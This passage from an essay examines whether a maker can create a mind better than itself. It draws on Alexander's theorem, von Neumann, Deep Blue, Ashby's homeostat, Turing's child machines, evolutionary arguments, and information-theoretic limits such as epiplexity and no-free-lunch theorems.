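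The machine might also learn things after its maker has finished it. Alexander replies that at any moment the machine will have made only finitely many observations, so one could tell the maker what they were and then compare the two. The theorem then holds, but only for a maker who has been given everything the machine has learned. If a machine has read ten million books and its maker has read a thousand, the theorem shows only that the maker would rank above the machine if he had read the other books too.

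The condition about truthfulness matters most. An agent that accepts only the usual axioms of arithmetic could write a short program that derives theorems from the much stronger axioms of set theory. If those axioms are true, the program ranks above the agent, even though the agent wrote it alone and knows every line of it. But the agent doesn't know that the axioms are true. So under the theorem, a maker can write out something better than itself, but it can't also be certain that everything the result asserts is true.

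Two makers can escape the theorem if each writes half of a machine's code and hides it from the other, and they trust each other. Both can then trust the machine, but neither knows all of its code, so step 2 of the proof fails for both. Their machine might therefore outrank them, though this isn't guaranteed. If a single earlier maker built both of them and could work out the code and truthfulness of what they build, the machine still ranks below that earlier maker. Hardly anyone on a large software project has read all the code, so human teams meet the condition for escaping the theorem without deliberate secrecy.

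A trained model falls outside the theorem for a different reason. Its developers have its code in the relevant sense, because they can copy out every weight and every step of arithmetic that uses them, but they can't vouch for its truthfulness. Language models sometimes assert falsehoods, so they are not truthful agents in Alexander's sense, and no developer can prove from billions of weights that a model's other assertions are true. The theorem therefore puts no limit on trained models, or on most large hand-written programs, because their programmers keep finding mistakes in them for years.

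### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann considered a similar limit on complexity two decades before people began to worry about software projects of that size. If one machine can build another, the first seems to need a full description of the second, plus the equipment to read the description and carry it out. The builder should therefore be more complex than what it builds, and each generation should be simpler than the last. But living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complex.

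To resolve the conflict, von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir of spare parts, of which about a dozen kinds would be enough. One component, A, builds whatever a set of instructions describes. A second, B, copies instructions. A third, C, has A build the described machine and B copy the instructions, then puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe A, B and C, the machine reproduces. If they also describe another device, it builds that device as well.

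Component A can build things larger and more complex than itself because the instructions supply the extra complexity. It doesn't have to contain a description of everything it might build, just as a printer doesn't have to contain every book. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build their equals or even "construct higher entities".

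This refutes the general claim that a product must be simpler than its producer. It helps less with designing a better mind, because the constructor A needs instructions and von Neumann's scheme does not explain who writes them. He observed that a chance change to the part describing the further device would alter what the machine builds but leave it able to reproduce. Such changes would supply instructions that nobody wrote, though most would presumably be useless. Complexity is also different from intelligence, so a machine with more parts may not be more intelligent.

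### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, is a better test of what people can achieve by writing rules. IBM's engineers built it largely by hand, and they were not chess masters, as the writer Kevin Kelly points out in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*. Many people had long thought it impossible to build a machine that played better than any human, partly because even masters couldn't explain how they chose their moves.

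It could do so because search makes crude rules much more effective. Suppose a program values positions only by counting pieces. Without looking ahead, it will reject a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate five moves later, because the sacrifice loses a queen. If it searches five moves ahead, it reaches the checkmate, which even the simplest rule can identify. Deep Blue's rules for valuing positions were much more elaborate, but they gained from search in the same way.

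Kelly was reluctant to count the match as a clear success. He argued that Kasparov lost the second game mainly because one brilliant move rattled him by convincing him that a human player was behind the machine. Kelly inferred that Kasparov had lost to an intelligence very like a human's rather than a greater one. But Kasparov's nerves don't explain how engineers who could not have seriously challenged him themselves built a machine that could. Whether or not Deep Blue was better than Kasparov in some deeper sense, it was far better at chess than the people who wrote its rules.

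Deep Blue is a counterexample to the idea that a designer's skill limits a hand-written program. It doesn't conflict with Alexander's theorem, which allows machines to be faster and better at practical problems. It also doesn't show that people can write out better judgement than they have, because it won largely by calculation.

### Einstein's equations

In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral dissertation, Yang (2026) looked for a case in which something a person wrote was right where its author was wrong. In 1915 Albert Einstein published the equations of general relativity, which relate the curvature of space and time to the matter and energy in them. Two years later he applied them to the universe as a whole, which astronomers then believed was static. He found that his equations did not permit a static universe with matter in it.

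The difficulty is easiest to see if space is flat. Let *a* be the scale of the universe, so that all distances grow in proportion to it, let *ȧ* be the rate at which it changes, and let ρ be the density of matter. The equations then give

(*ȧ*/*a*)² = 8πGρ/3

where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant. In a static universe *ȧ* is zero, so the left side is zero, and ρ must be zero as well. A static universe would have to be empty. Einstein worked with a closed, curved space, for which the formula has another term, but a universe of that kind containing matter cannot stay at rest either. He added a term to his equations, the cosmological constant, to hold the universe still. In 1922 Alexander Friedmann worked out solutions that change with time, and in 1929 Edwin Hubble reported that galaxies are receding from us at speeds roughly proportional to their distance.

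Yang concludes that the equations "knew more than Einstein did". He calls the analogy "suggestive, not rigorous", and says that his own experiments with self-improving AI succeeded through quantity rather than quality. The analogy does refute Gödel's remark as a claim about human makers, since Einstein wrote every symbol of the theory and rejected one of its main consequences. The history complicates Yang's conclusion slightly, however. The original equations ruled out a static universe but allowed a contracting one, so it took observations to establish that ours is expanding. Cosmologists have also since brought back the cosmological constant to explain why the expansion is speeding up.

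Equations can't work out their own consequences, so Friedmann had to derive the solutions to Einstein's, and his mind was much like Einstein's. A machine that derived the consequences itself and recognised which of them mattered would be a closer parallel to a better mind. Einstein's case shows that people can write down the starting point for knowledge they lack, which is one of the things such a machine would need.

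### How able a maker has to be

If a mind can sometimes make a better one, it may need some minimum ability to do so. In The Technium, Kelly observes that a frog certainly can't design a mind better than its own, and that a chimpanzee probably can't. He considers it an act of faith to assume, as people tend to, that humanity is above the threshold, at least collectively. He suspects that people confuse being able to imagine a superior mind with being able to build one. Perhaps we differ from chimpanzees only in being able to imagine a better mind that we still can't build.

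Hall noted that a mind's ability to build its equal does not show that it can build its superior, let alone that its successors could keep improving without limit. He called the level at which unlimited improvement becomes possible "universality", and asked whether it exists and whether people have reached it. He also distinguished universality from speed. He estimated that ten years of hardware progress would let a human-level AI run a thousand times as fast and complete a college course in ten minutes. It would get through an enormous amount of work, but it might still be unable to understand anything that a patient human couldn't.

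The case against universality rested partly on experience. Since the 1950s, researchers had tried to write programs that would keep improving themselves, but the programs had always stalled. Two of the most promising, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, appeared to work well at first and then stopped making progress. By 2007, so many attempts had ended this way that some researchers spoke of the "bootstrap fallacy". There was also a theoretical argument that every learner needs a built-in preference for certain kinds of explanation, or it could never generalise from what it has seen. A strong preference makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it too slow to be useful.

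Hall replied mainly by pointing to the scientific community. A single scientist has a limited memory, gets set in his ways and dies, but science as a whole has repeatedly abandoned its basic assumptions and has shown no sign of reaching a limit. Scientists also start with different preferences, so even if most have the wrong ones for a given subject, someone may have the right ones. Hall concluded that the community is universal even if the average person falls slightly short of universality, and that a machine imitating a community of researchers could be universal too.

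This is good evidence that people can keep learning, but weaker evidence that they can design better minds. Until recently, science had improved people's knowledge and tools but left their brains much the same. Scientists also make progress by proposing ideas, many of them wrong, and eliminating some of them through experiments, rather than by writing out what they already understand. If the scientific community does lie above the threshold, this may be because it can discover things that none of its members had to understand beforehand.

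The failures that Hall described are not strong evidence for a ceiling either, because they show only that particular programs, on the computers of their day, stopped improving. The apes that humans descend from couldn't have designed a mind any more than a chimpanzee can, yet they had descendants more intelligent than themselves without anyone designing them.

### How sharp the contrast with training is

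A hand-written system can outperform its makers. Deep Blue's makers wrote most of its rules and could not beat it at chess. Trained systems also involve direct design, since people write the training procedure for every neural network by hand and understand each line of it about as well as Turing understood his chess rules. The results of that procedure still go beyond what its designers could have written. The usual contrast, in which makers limit hand-written systems but not trained ones, is therefore too simple.

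Direct design and training differ mainly in which abilities they can produce. A person who designs a system directly must describe the ability, or a procedure such as search that can replace it. This works for chess, where a few rules define every legal move and every win. It works badly for recognising a triangle in a few smudges of shading, because nobody can list what counts as one. A person who trains a network needs only examples or a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and a child can say which drawings look like triangles. Hall concluded that if people can program the ability to learn at all, they might as well program it first and let the machine learn the rest.

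The one advantage direct design keeps is that its makers can give a reason for each rule and check it. That advantage shrinks as programs grow, and Alexander's theorem suggests that part of it must disappear whenever a machine knows more mathematics than its maker, however the maker built it. People who want a machine that knows more than they do will have to rely on evidence other than their own complete proof that it is truthful.

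## Random variation and selection as a way past the designer's limits

A designer who cannot describe an ability may still recognise its results. In 1952 Ashby used this idea to argue that a machine could outplay its designer at chess. He made the argument in a talk at a cybernetics conference in New York and in a journal paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* He excluded machines that win by calculating further ahead than their makers, as Deep Blue later did, and required his machine to win through better judgement.

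### A chess player that tries things at random

Suppose a mediocre player writes rules telling a machine which moves to consider. The rules will throw out moves he thinks are bad, and he will usually be right. But he will also misjudge some very good moves, such as a sacrifice that brings an advantage only ten moves later, and the machine will never play those because his rules throw them out too. Ashby had already noticed this problem. *Chess*, a page in the index to his private journal, lists a 1951 entry on how eliminating wrong moves may eliminate too much.

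A random source can vary a chess machine's moves, or its way of judging positions, independently of the designer's preferences. Most of the variations will be bad, but occasionally one will be very good. The machine keeps what wins and discards what loses. The designer has to supply the random source and the selection procedure, and he has to be able to recognise checkmate, which any beginner can do. He doesn't have to know why a winning method wins. Ashby concluded that the designer's own ideas about chess need not limit how well the machine plays.

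However, the machine's opponents may limit how well it learns to play. If it plays only against its designer, it will keep any strategy that beats him, which might be a simple trap that a stronger player would notice. It could then outplay its designer without becoming good at chess. To get much further, it would need opponents who exploit its mistakes.

### What randomness contributes

Two engineers at the conference objected. Julian Bigelow, who had worked with von Neumann on an early computer, argued that randomness adds no information. Jerome Wiesner argued that a random search does no better than a systematic one.

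Bigelow was right about the random source alone. Ashby made much the same point in his 1956 paper on amplifying intelligence, which opens *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected papers. He imagined a child doodling rows of thirteen symbols, each from a set of fifty. Sooner or later the child will write cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1, a basic truth of trigonometry. Ashby calculated that, on a suitable code, the molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air produce this equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. This doesn't help anyone learn trigonometry, because the collisions produce false equations just as readily. A child who learns some mathematics becomes more selective and writes less, leaving out the false equations.

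Turing had defended random search two years before the conference, using the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The answer is 81, which is (8 + 1)². Counting up from 51 takes 31 tries to reach it, whereas random draws, which can repeat, take about 150 on average. So the puzzle rather supports Wiesner. But Turing was thinking of problems with many solutions, where repeats matter little and a systematic search might have to go through a very long stretch with no solutions. He also pointed out that evolution cannot search systematically, because nothing records which combinations of genes have already occurred.

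Neither objection defeats Ashby's conclusion. The machine needs candidates that the designer has not filtered and information about how they turn out. It doesn't need randomness, because a systematic search through every legal move would also reach the sacrifice that the mediocre player rejected.

A combination lock shows how much that information can matter. Ten dials with ten digits each allow ten billion combinations. A thief who knows none of the digits and learns only whether the lock has opened will need about five billion tries on average, whatever order he chooses. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, he needs at most a hundred. The result of a chess game is much less helpful than a click, since a loss shows only that something was wrong somewhere in the game. But the result doesn't depend on the designer's opinions, so it can correct them. A more general form of Bigelow's objection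 is about whether any computation can add information to its inputs, but a machine receives new inputs with each new game it plays.

### Selection in two stages

In his 1956 paper, Ashby answers a critic who says that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. He compares the critic to a medieval engineer who knew about levers, cogs and pulleys, and concluded that no machine worked by a man could put out more work than the man put in. Yet one stoker can keep all the wheels in a factory turning by shovelling coal into the furnace that powers them. Neither shovelling nor burning the coal creates energy, but burning it releases far more than the stoker used to lift it.

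Ashby proposed that a designer could use a small amount of selection to start a large amount of selection. For example, a gardener who chooses a sieve determines which stones it will remove from the soil, without picking out any himself.

He measured selection in bits. Choosing one of *N* candidates is a selection of log₂ *N* bits, so each bit halves the field. Suppose a man needs a plumber, knows only Brown and Green, and chooses Green. This is a selection of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, so his one-bit choice has directed a selection of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

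The other 14.6 bits came from the people who compiled the directory, just as the factory's energy came from the coal. This doesn't weaken Ashby's argument, which requires only that the extra selection come from somewhere other than the designer. But the example is less convincing as a measure of intelligence, because if the directory were twice as long, the secretary would make a 16.6-bit selection without needing any more judgement.

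Ashby saw selection almost everywhere. Principia Cybernetica Web quotes him as saying that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". In this sense, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has selected the bottom. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, regards some of these claims as overstatements, because certain chaotic systems never settle. Even where the claim is true, selection alone happens too easily to count as intelligence. Conant (1981) was more careful than Ashby. In his introduction to *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, the collection that reprints the paper, he writes that amplifying selection amplifies intelligence "to the extent that the essence of intelligence is selection".

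### The homeostat

Ashby had already built a machine, the homeostat, that selected without further help from him. It had four boxes, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and each box sent a current to the other three. The currents moved the magnets, which in turn changed the currents. With some settings, the magnets came to rest near the centre and returned there after a push, but with others they swung further and further out.

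When a magnet swung too far, a switch in its box moved to the next of 25 positions, which altered the strength and direction of the currents reaching that magnet. Ashby had taken the values at random from a printed table. Four switches with 25 positions each allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, though in 1956 he gave the number as about 300,000. The switches kept moving until they reached a combination that held all the magnets steady. Ashby had decided what would count as success but had not worked out which combinations would achieve it.

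He also tested the machine with complications he hadn't thought of when he built it. In one test he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so they had to move together. The machine became unstable, its switches moved, and it settled again. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable once more, so its new settings had been suited to the fibre.

Ashby thought this ability could be useful. An ordinary autopilot keeps a plane level only if someone connects it correctly to the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that control roll. If a mechanic connects it backwards, it makes every roll worse. A homeostat in its place would change its settings until the plane levelled out, provided it found settings that worked before the plane crashed.

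The homeostat did not get cleverer with practice, because the failure of one setting did not guide its choice of the next. Ashby's 1956 paper proves that if a machine of this general type settles down, then the condition its designer asked for must hold. The proof does not show that the machine will ever settle, or that it will do so within a human lifetime.

### How long the search takes

Ashby expected this complaint and made a rough estimate of the time needed. He supposed that White and Black each had ten pieces, and that each piece could move to one of six squares. He put the possibilities at each step at about 6¹⁰, and calculated that a machine testing a million a second would need nearly a billion billion years to examine two moves by each side. His estimate is far too high for chess, because only one piece moves at a time. On his assumptions, each side has about 60 possible moves,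 so two moves by each side give 60⁴, or about 13 million sequences, which the same machine could test in about 13 seconds.

Ashby's best reply to the complaint is that the search time depends mainly on how the problem divides into parts, which his error happens to illustrate. Suppose that a design has a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible versions. If the machine can test only complete designs, it has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ to search. At one test a second, the number of years needed would have nearly two thousand digits, and testing a million million designs a second would remove only twelve of those digits. But if the machine can test each part separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day.

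Few interesting problems divide up so neatly, but in many of them a small change to a design makes only a small difference to the result, so the machine can move step by step towards better designs without trying them all. Ashby gave the example of aircraft, whose behaviour mostly changes smoothly as engineers adjust the design. He thought chess was a poor test of a mechanical brain because moving a piece by one square can completely change the value of a position.

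Much of the success of neural networks comes from this kind of smoothness. If developers had to set a billion weights by switching at random, as the homeostat did, they would never finish. But the slope of the error shows which way to adjust every weight at once. Training is therefore a far better informed search than Ashby's, though it still doesn't require the designer to know where it will end.

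### Turing's pupils

Turing and Ashby had been in touch about these ideas since 1946. *The Action of the Brain* (Greif, 2018) quotes a letter in which Turing told Ashby that the computer he was designing could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them". Turing suggested that Ashby use this computer for his experiments instead of building a special machine, but Ashby built the homeostat anyway.

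One of the unorganised machines in Turing's 1948 report worked in much this way. It started with an incomplete table of instructions. Whenever it reached a situation the table did not cover, it made a random provisional entry and acted on it. A "pain" signal from the trainer cancelled all provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent.

In his 1950 paper, Turing combined this sort of teaching with a search for a machine that learns well. He hoped a child's mind was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that people could program something like it. They would probably not get it right at first, so they would have to build one child machine after another, try to teach each of them, and keep the designs that learned best. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's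 judgement to natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution, because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage and an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will remove it.

Turing also saw that a pupil can learn little from rewards and punishments alone. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to have other ways to communicate with the machine, such as a language for giving it orders.

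Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

Turing's child machine also needs a teacher to judge whether an answer deserves a reward, whereas the rules of chess determine whether a chess machine has won. A teacher who can't tell a good proof from a plausible bad one will reward both, and the machine will learn to produce whichever is easier.

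### The maker together with the environment

According to Conant's summary of the 1952 paper, Ashby argued that if a machine ends up with more design than its maker gave it, the rest comes from the environment, which sends the machine information through its experience. The true designer is therefore the maker and the environment together. The chess player's environment consists of its opponents and their games, while the homeostat's included a glass fibre.

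Conant connected this with the argument from design, a traditional argument for the existence of God. That argument relies on the supposedly self-evident premise that a machine can't show more design than its designer put into it. If Ashby was right, this premise holds only for the designer and environment combined, not for the explicit designer alone.

In 1962, Ashby concluded that nothing strictly organises itself, which may look like a retreat from this position. He applied this conclusion even to systems that change from a bad way of behaving to a good one, writing that "no machine can be self-organizing in this sense" (quoted in *More on self-organisation varieties*).

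Shalizi doubts that most people use the word so strictly, but the conclusion fits the 1952 argument well. In both cases, the improvement depends on what lies outside the machine. Ashby therefore gives no reason to think that a machine connected to opponents, experiments or a large library must stay at the level its designer gave it. His argument does count against the idea that a program can become wiser in isolation by rewriting itself.

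### Evolution as an existence proof

Variation and selection produced minds long before anyone built a homeostat. Genes mutate and recombine without foresight, and animals that leave more descendants pass on more of their genes. For most of its history, nothing involved in this process understood it, yet it produced human beings. Unless some intelligence secretly guided it, intelligence does not have to come from an equal or greater intelligence.

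Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that people can build human-level AI because evolution produced human-level intelligence. He reasoned that evolution did so without intelligence or forethought, and that people, who have both, should be able to work much faster. He concluded that they will build it within centuries unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them.

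The argument is weakest in its step from what evolution did to what people can do. Chalmers considered the objections that evolution might have needed help from a superior intelligence, a process that is not mechanical, an enormously complex history that nobody could repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. He replied by restating the premise to say that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles. Someone who believes in guidance or extraordinary luck must then deny that premise, which he thought implausible. But the restatement doesn't answer the objection about history, because a mechanical process can still take too long for anyone to repeat.

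### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Evolution took nearly four billion years, even with vast numbers of organisms living at once. If people had to raise candidate minds one at a time, for twenty years each, a thousand candidates would take 20,000 years. They can save much of this time by running many candidates together on fast machines and by reusing what evolution has already produced. For example, they can give a machine a camera without first reinventing eyes. They can also learn more from each trial, because the slope of the error gives a separate correction for each weight, while an animal's death doesn't reveal which of its genes was at fault.

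Choosing what to select for is harder. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, and favoured intelligence only where it helped with that. Bacteria leave descendants very well without a brain, so an engineer who copied evolution's criterion might get something like bacteria. To select for intelligence directly, he needs a test that more intelligent systems pass more often and that still works on systems more intelligent than he is.

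Ashby hoped to use his method on society, and his example shows how a test can go wrong. The designer would ask for an organisation that was stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. A state that conscripted the unemployed and imposed a permanent curfew might meet all three conditions, and the machine would then stop searching. If the machine searched by altering the real economy, people would also live through each arrangement it tried and rejected. Ashby suggested searching in models to save time, which would also avoid this problem, but an arrangement that works in a model may not work outside it.

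Our own existence is also poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Only intelligent beings can ask how often evolution produces intelligence, so they will always find that it did so on their own planet. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners will find that every ticket won, whatever the real odds were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises a 2012 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on this observation bias. Whether intelligence evolves on one in ten Earth-like planets or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, its observers see the same thing.

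Other species provide better evidence. Octopuses, elephants and corvids (the crow family) have each evolved some traits associated with intelligence. People could have existed to ask the question even if none of these animals had become clever, so the bias does not apply to them in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that such effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument".

However, these animals suggest only that evolution can produce abilities like an octopus's or a crow's fairly readily. Getting from there to human intelligence may have taken rare luck. That would make evolution's result harder to repeat, but human intelligence would still have come from a process with no intelligence, even if it arose on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

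### Methods that can go past the human level

Matching evolution would take AI only as far as the human level. To argue that AI could go further, Chalmers introduced the idea of an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a human brain neuron by neuron isn't either, because a more exact simulation would be no more intelligent than the original brain, though such simulations might speed up the search for another method. Chalmers thought machine learning and artificial evolution were likely to be extendible, because people could improve the algorithm and run it for longer. If human-level AI comes from such a method, he argued, AI more intelligent than any person should follow within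 decades.

An extendible method can, by definition, be extended to produce more intelligent systems, so the answer depends almost entirely on whether the method that reaches the human level is extendible. A method's earlier progress can't settle this, because the method might improve steadily up to that level and then stop. Chalmers considered two reasons it might stop there and found neither very plausible. One is that people may already be about as intelligent as anything can easily become. The other is that people may be able to create systems as intelligent as themselves but no more intelligent.

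It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were near the limit of what is possible. A human brain has to grow from a single cell, pass through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and none of these restrictions applies to a building full of computers. Turing noted in 1950 that machine parts comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

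A limit on what people can create is harder to dismiss, because it may depend on how they judge the results. If training rewards only resemblance to human work, extending it is rather like making a more exact simulation of a brain, and a perfect score would mean a perfect copy. If training rewards winning at chess, a better player keeps scoring higher as long as there are opponents left to beat, and the reward does not treat the human level of play differently from any other.

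## Whether mathematics limits what training can produce

Even if a training signal keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, a theorem might show that no training procedure can exceed that level. Critics have argued this from results in information theory, learning theory and computer science. Most of the theorems are sound. The dispute is about whether training meets their assumptions, and whether the theorems limit ability or something else.

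### Processing and information

Bigelow told Ashby that randomness adds no information. A more general objection is that no processing does. Suppose a camera takes a blurred photograph of a car's number plate, and software then sharpens it. If the blur fits two plates equally well, no software can tell which of them the car had. The data processing inequality is the general form of this limit. Let *W* be the plate, *X* the photograph and *Y* the sharpened image. As long as the software sees only the photograph,

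I(*W*; *Y*) ≤ I(*W*; *X*)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another on average. If *W* is the world, *X* the training data and *Y* the trained model, it seems to follow that a model can't know more than its data.

For facts about the world, the information in the training data limits what a model can learn. If nothing in a library bears on how many coins a stranger has in his pocket, a model trained on the library cannot work out the number, however long it trains. But the limit applies to a fixed set of data, and a system that plays games or runs experiments keeps getting new data. The limit also depends on all the data together, so it can be far above what any one author knew.

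A related bound concerns the length of descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*) of a piece of data is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very low complexity, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million. If a program *f* turns *x* into *f*(*x*), then

K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *x* or *f*. The reason is simple: one can always describe the output by giving the input, the program and an instruction to run one on the other. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules and games against itself, started from a short description and used no human games. By this measure, its trained network contains hardly more than the short program that produced it.

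Both bounds ignore how much computation is needed. Checkers shows how large this omission is. Its rules fit on a page and determine the result if both sides play perfectly, so in information theory, someone who knows the rules has no uncertainty about that result. A short program could print the correct result for each of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, so the complete table has a low Kolmogorov complexity.

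Yet nobody knew the result for certain until Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that it is a draw. Their project began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak. They worked backwards from the end of the game until they had the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the start, through roughly 10¹⁴ positions, until the lines of play needed for the proof reached positions they had already solved. The table for eight pieces first took them seven years to compute, but in 2001 better computers let them repeat the work in a month.

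By both bounds, all this work added almost nothing to the page of rules. The team still learned something, because a mind that has a fact does not necessarily have all its consequences. Turing described the assumption that it does as a mistake.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a simple example of the same gap. A coin is hidden in one of 1,024 closed boxes. The contents of the boxes determine the coin's location, which amounts to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. A person with time to open only half the boxes gains 5.5 bits on average, while someone who can open them all gains the full 10. The data processing inequality limits both people to 10 bits and gives no reason to expect one to do better than the other. Zenil and his co-authors write that the inequality sets an upper limit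 but doesn't help anyone choose a method.

### What a learner with limited computing power can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that does take computing into account. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data *X* within a time limit *T*. Each program *P* has a length |*P*|, and it leaves some of the data unexplained, at a cost of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*) bits on average. Choose the program that makes the total as small as possible:

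*P*\* = the program that minimises |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this much time can usefully extract. The bits still needed to encode the data once *P*\* is given are the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such a learner. A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a short one that assigns both sides equal probability. A million alternating zeros and ones also have almost none, because a short program predicts them all. English text has much more, because predicting it well takes grammar, facts and much else.

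Under this measure, computing can create information. The researchers tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off, where a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, all about equally short. The researchers ran three of them for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

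With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models quickly learned to predict the result and then had nothing more to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress, because they could not distinguish the result from random data. With rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training and learned a lot of structure. The three programs had almost the same length and took the same computing power to run, so neither length nor computing power determines how much a model can learn from the output.

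Extracting structure can also help with other tasks. Finzi and his co-authors trained models on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. Both formats contain the same information in the classical sense, but working out the position from the moves is easy, and the reverse is much harder. Models trained on the harder format extracted more structure. After some further training, they were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

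A model can even learn a method that the program generating its data never used. In another experiment, a program made a random table giving the probability that any one of eight symbols would follow any other, and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The model was shown only part of the table, so to predict the sequence well it had to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols it had already seen. The models learned to do this, although the program had the whole table and never had to estimate anything. Similarly, a novelist who chooses the murderer before she starts writing doesn't have to deduce who did it, but a reader who wants to predict the last chapter does.

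However, extracting more structure than the source contains does not always make a learner better than the source. The researchers showed this with rule 54. Models with little computing power learned a growing collection of approximate regularities about how patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, models that worked through the intermediate steps did better, probably because they had found the short exact rule. The measured epiplexity then fell sharply. The extra structure in the weaker models had been a substitute for computing power they lacked. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly notes that the measure can collapse for simulated markets if the learner has the simulator's code. With checkers, having the code would help less, because running it to the end takes years.

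The theory is also less complete than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues proved that data with growing amounts of epiplexity exist, assuming, as most of modern cryptography does, that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But the amount in the proof grows only with the logarithm of the data's size, far more slowly than they estimate for real text. They stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure is useful for a given task. Their work answers the objection that computation can never add anything worth learning, but it doesn't show that training will add what a particular task requires.

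### No free lunch

A different kind of theorem concerns learning and search methods in general. Suppose a lamp can flash only red or green, and every sequence of flashes is equally likely. After ten red flashes, predicting red is no better than predicting green, although most people would expect red. This is because exactly two sequences of eleven flashes begin with ten reds, and one of them ends in green. The same is true after any number of flashes.

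In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem for search, which shows that every search method does as well as random search when averaged over all possible problems. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) explains why. If a method relies on some pattern, such as good solutions lying close to one another, there are other problems in which relying on it leads the method away from the best solution. Over all possible problems, the gains and losses cancel.

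The average is taken mostly over problems that have no pattern. With 1,024 candidate solutions that are each either good or bad, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible problems, a number with 309 digits, and nearly all of them resemble the results of 1,024 coin flips. Fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than a complete list of which candidates are good. Real-world problems mostly do have patterns. For example, neighbouring dots in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and unsupported objects consistently fall. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

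The theorems also apply to people. On average across all possible problems, engineers would do no better than chance either, so a machine could match them by guessing. The theorems therefore cannot show that machines must remain less intelligent than their designers.

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, turned this line of thought into an argument about where a successful search gets its information. William Dembski is best known as an advocate of intelligent design, the view that life shows evidence of a designer. One of their examples is a lock with five wheels of ten digits each. Someone who tries eight different combinations has a 0.00008 probability of opening it. If he knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the probability rises to 0.00256. He is now 32 times as likely to succeed, and log₂ 32 = 5, so they say that he has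 brought five bits of "active information" to the search. They hold that a search algorithm cannot create such information, which comes from "the action of the programmer".

Their measure is useful for stating how much better a search does than blind guessing, but their claim about the programmer doesn't follow from it. They give listening to a lock's tumblers as another way to improve the odds, yet in that case the digits come from the lock, and the programmer contributes only the idea of listening. Similarly, the designer of Ashby's chess machine only had to recognise checkmate.

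One can then ask how the programmer found a method that uses the right information. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, argued that finding a good search is at least as hard as solving the original problem, and that the difficulty grows exponentially with the improvement wanted. In a related result, *The Famine of Forte* (2016) shows that if someone picks a problem without any knowledge of the subject, the chance that a given method will have an advantage of *b* bits on it falls exponentially as *b* grows. The chance of a 20-bit advantage is about one in a million.

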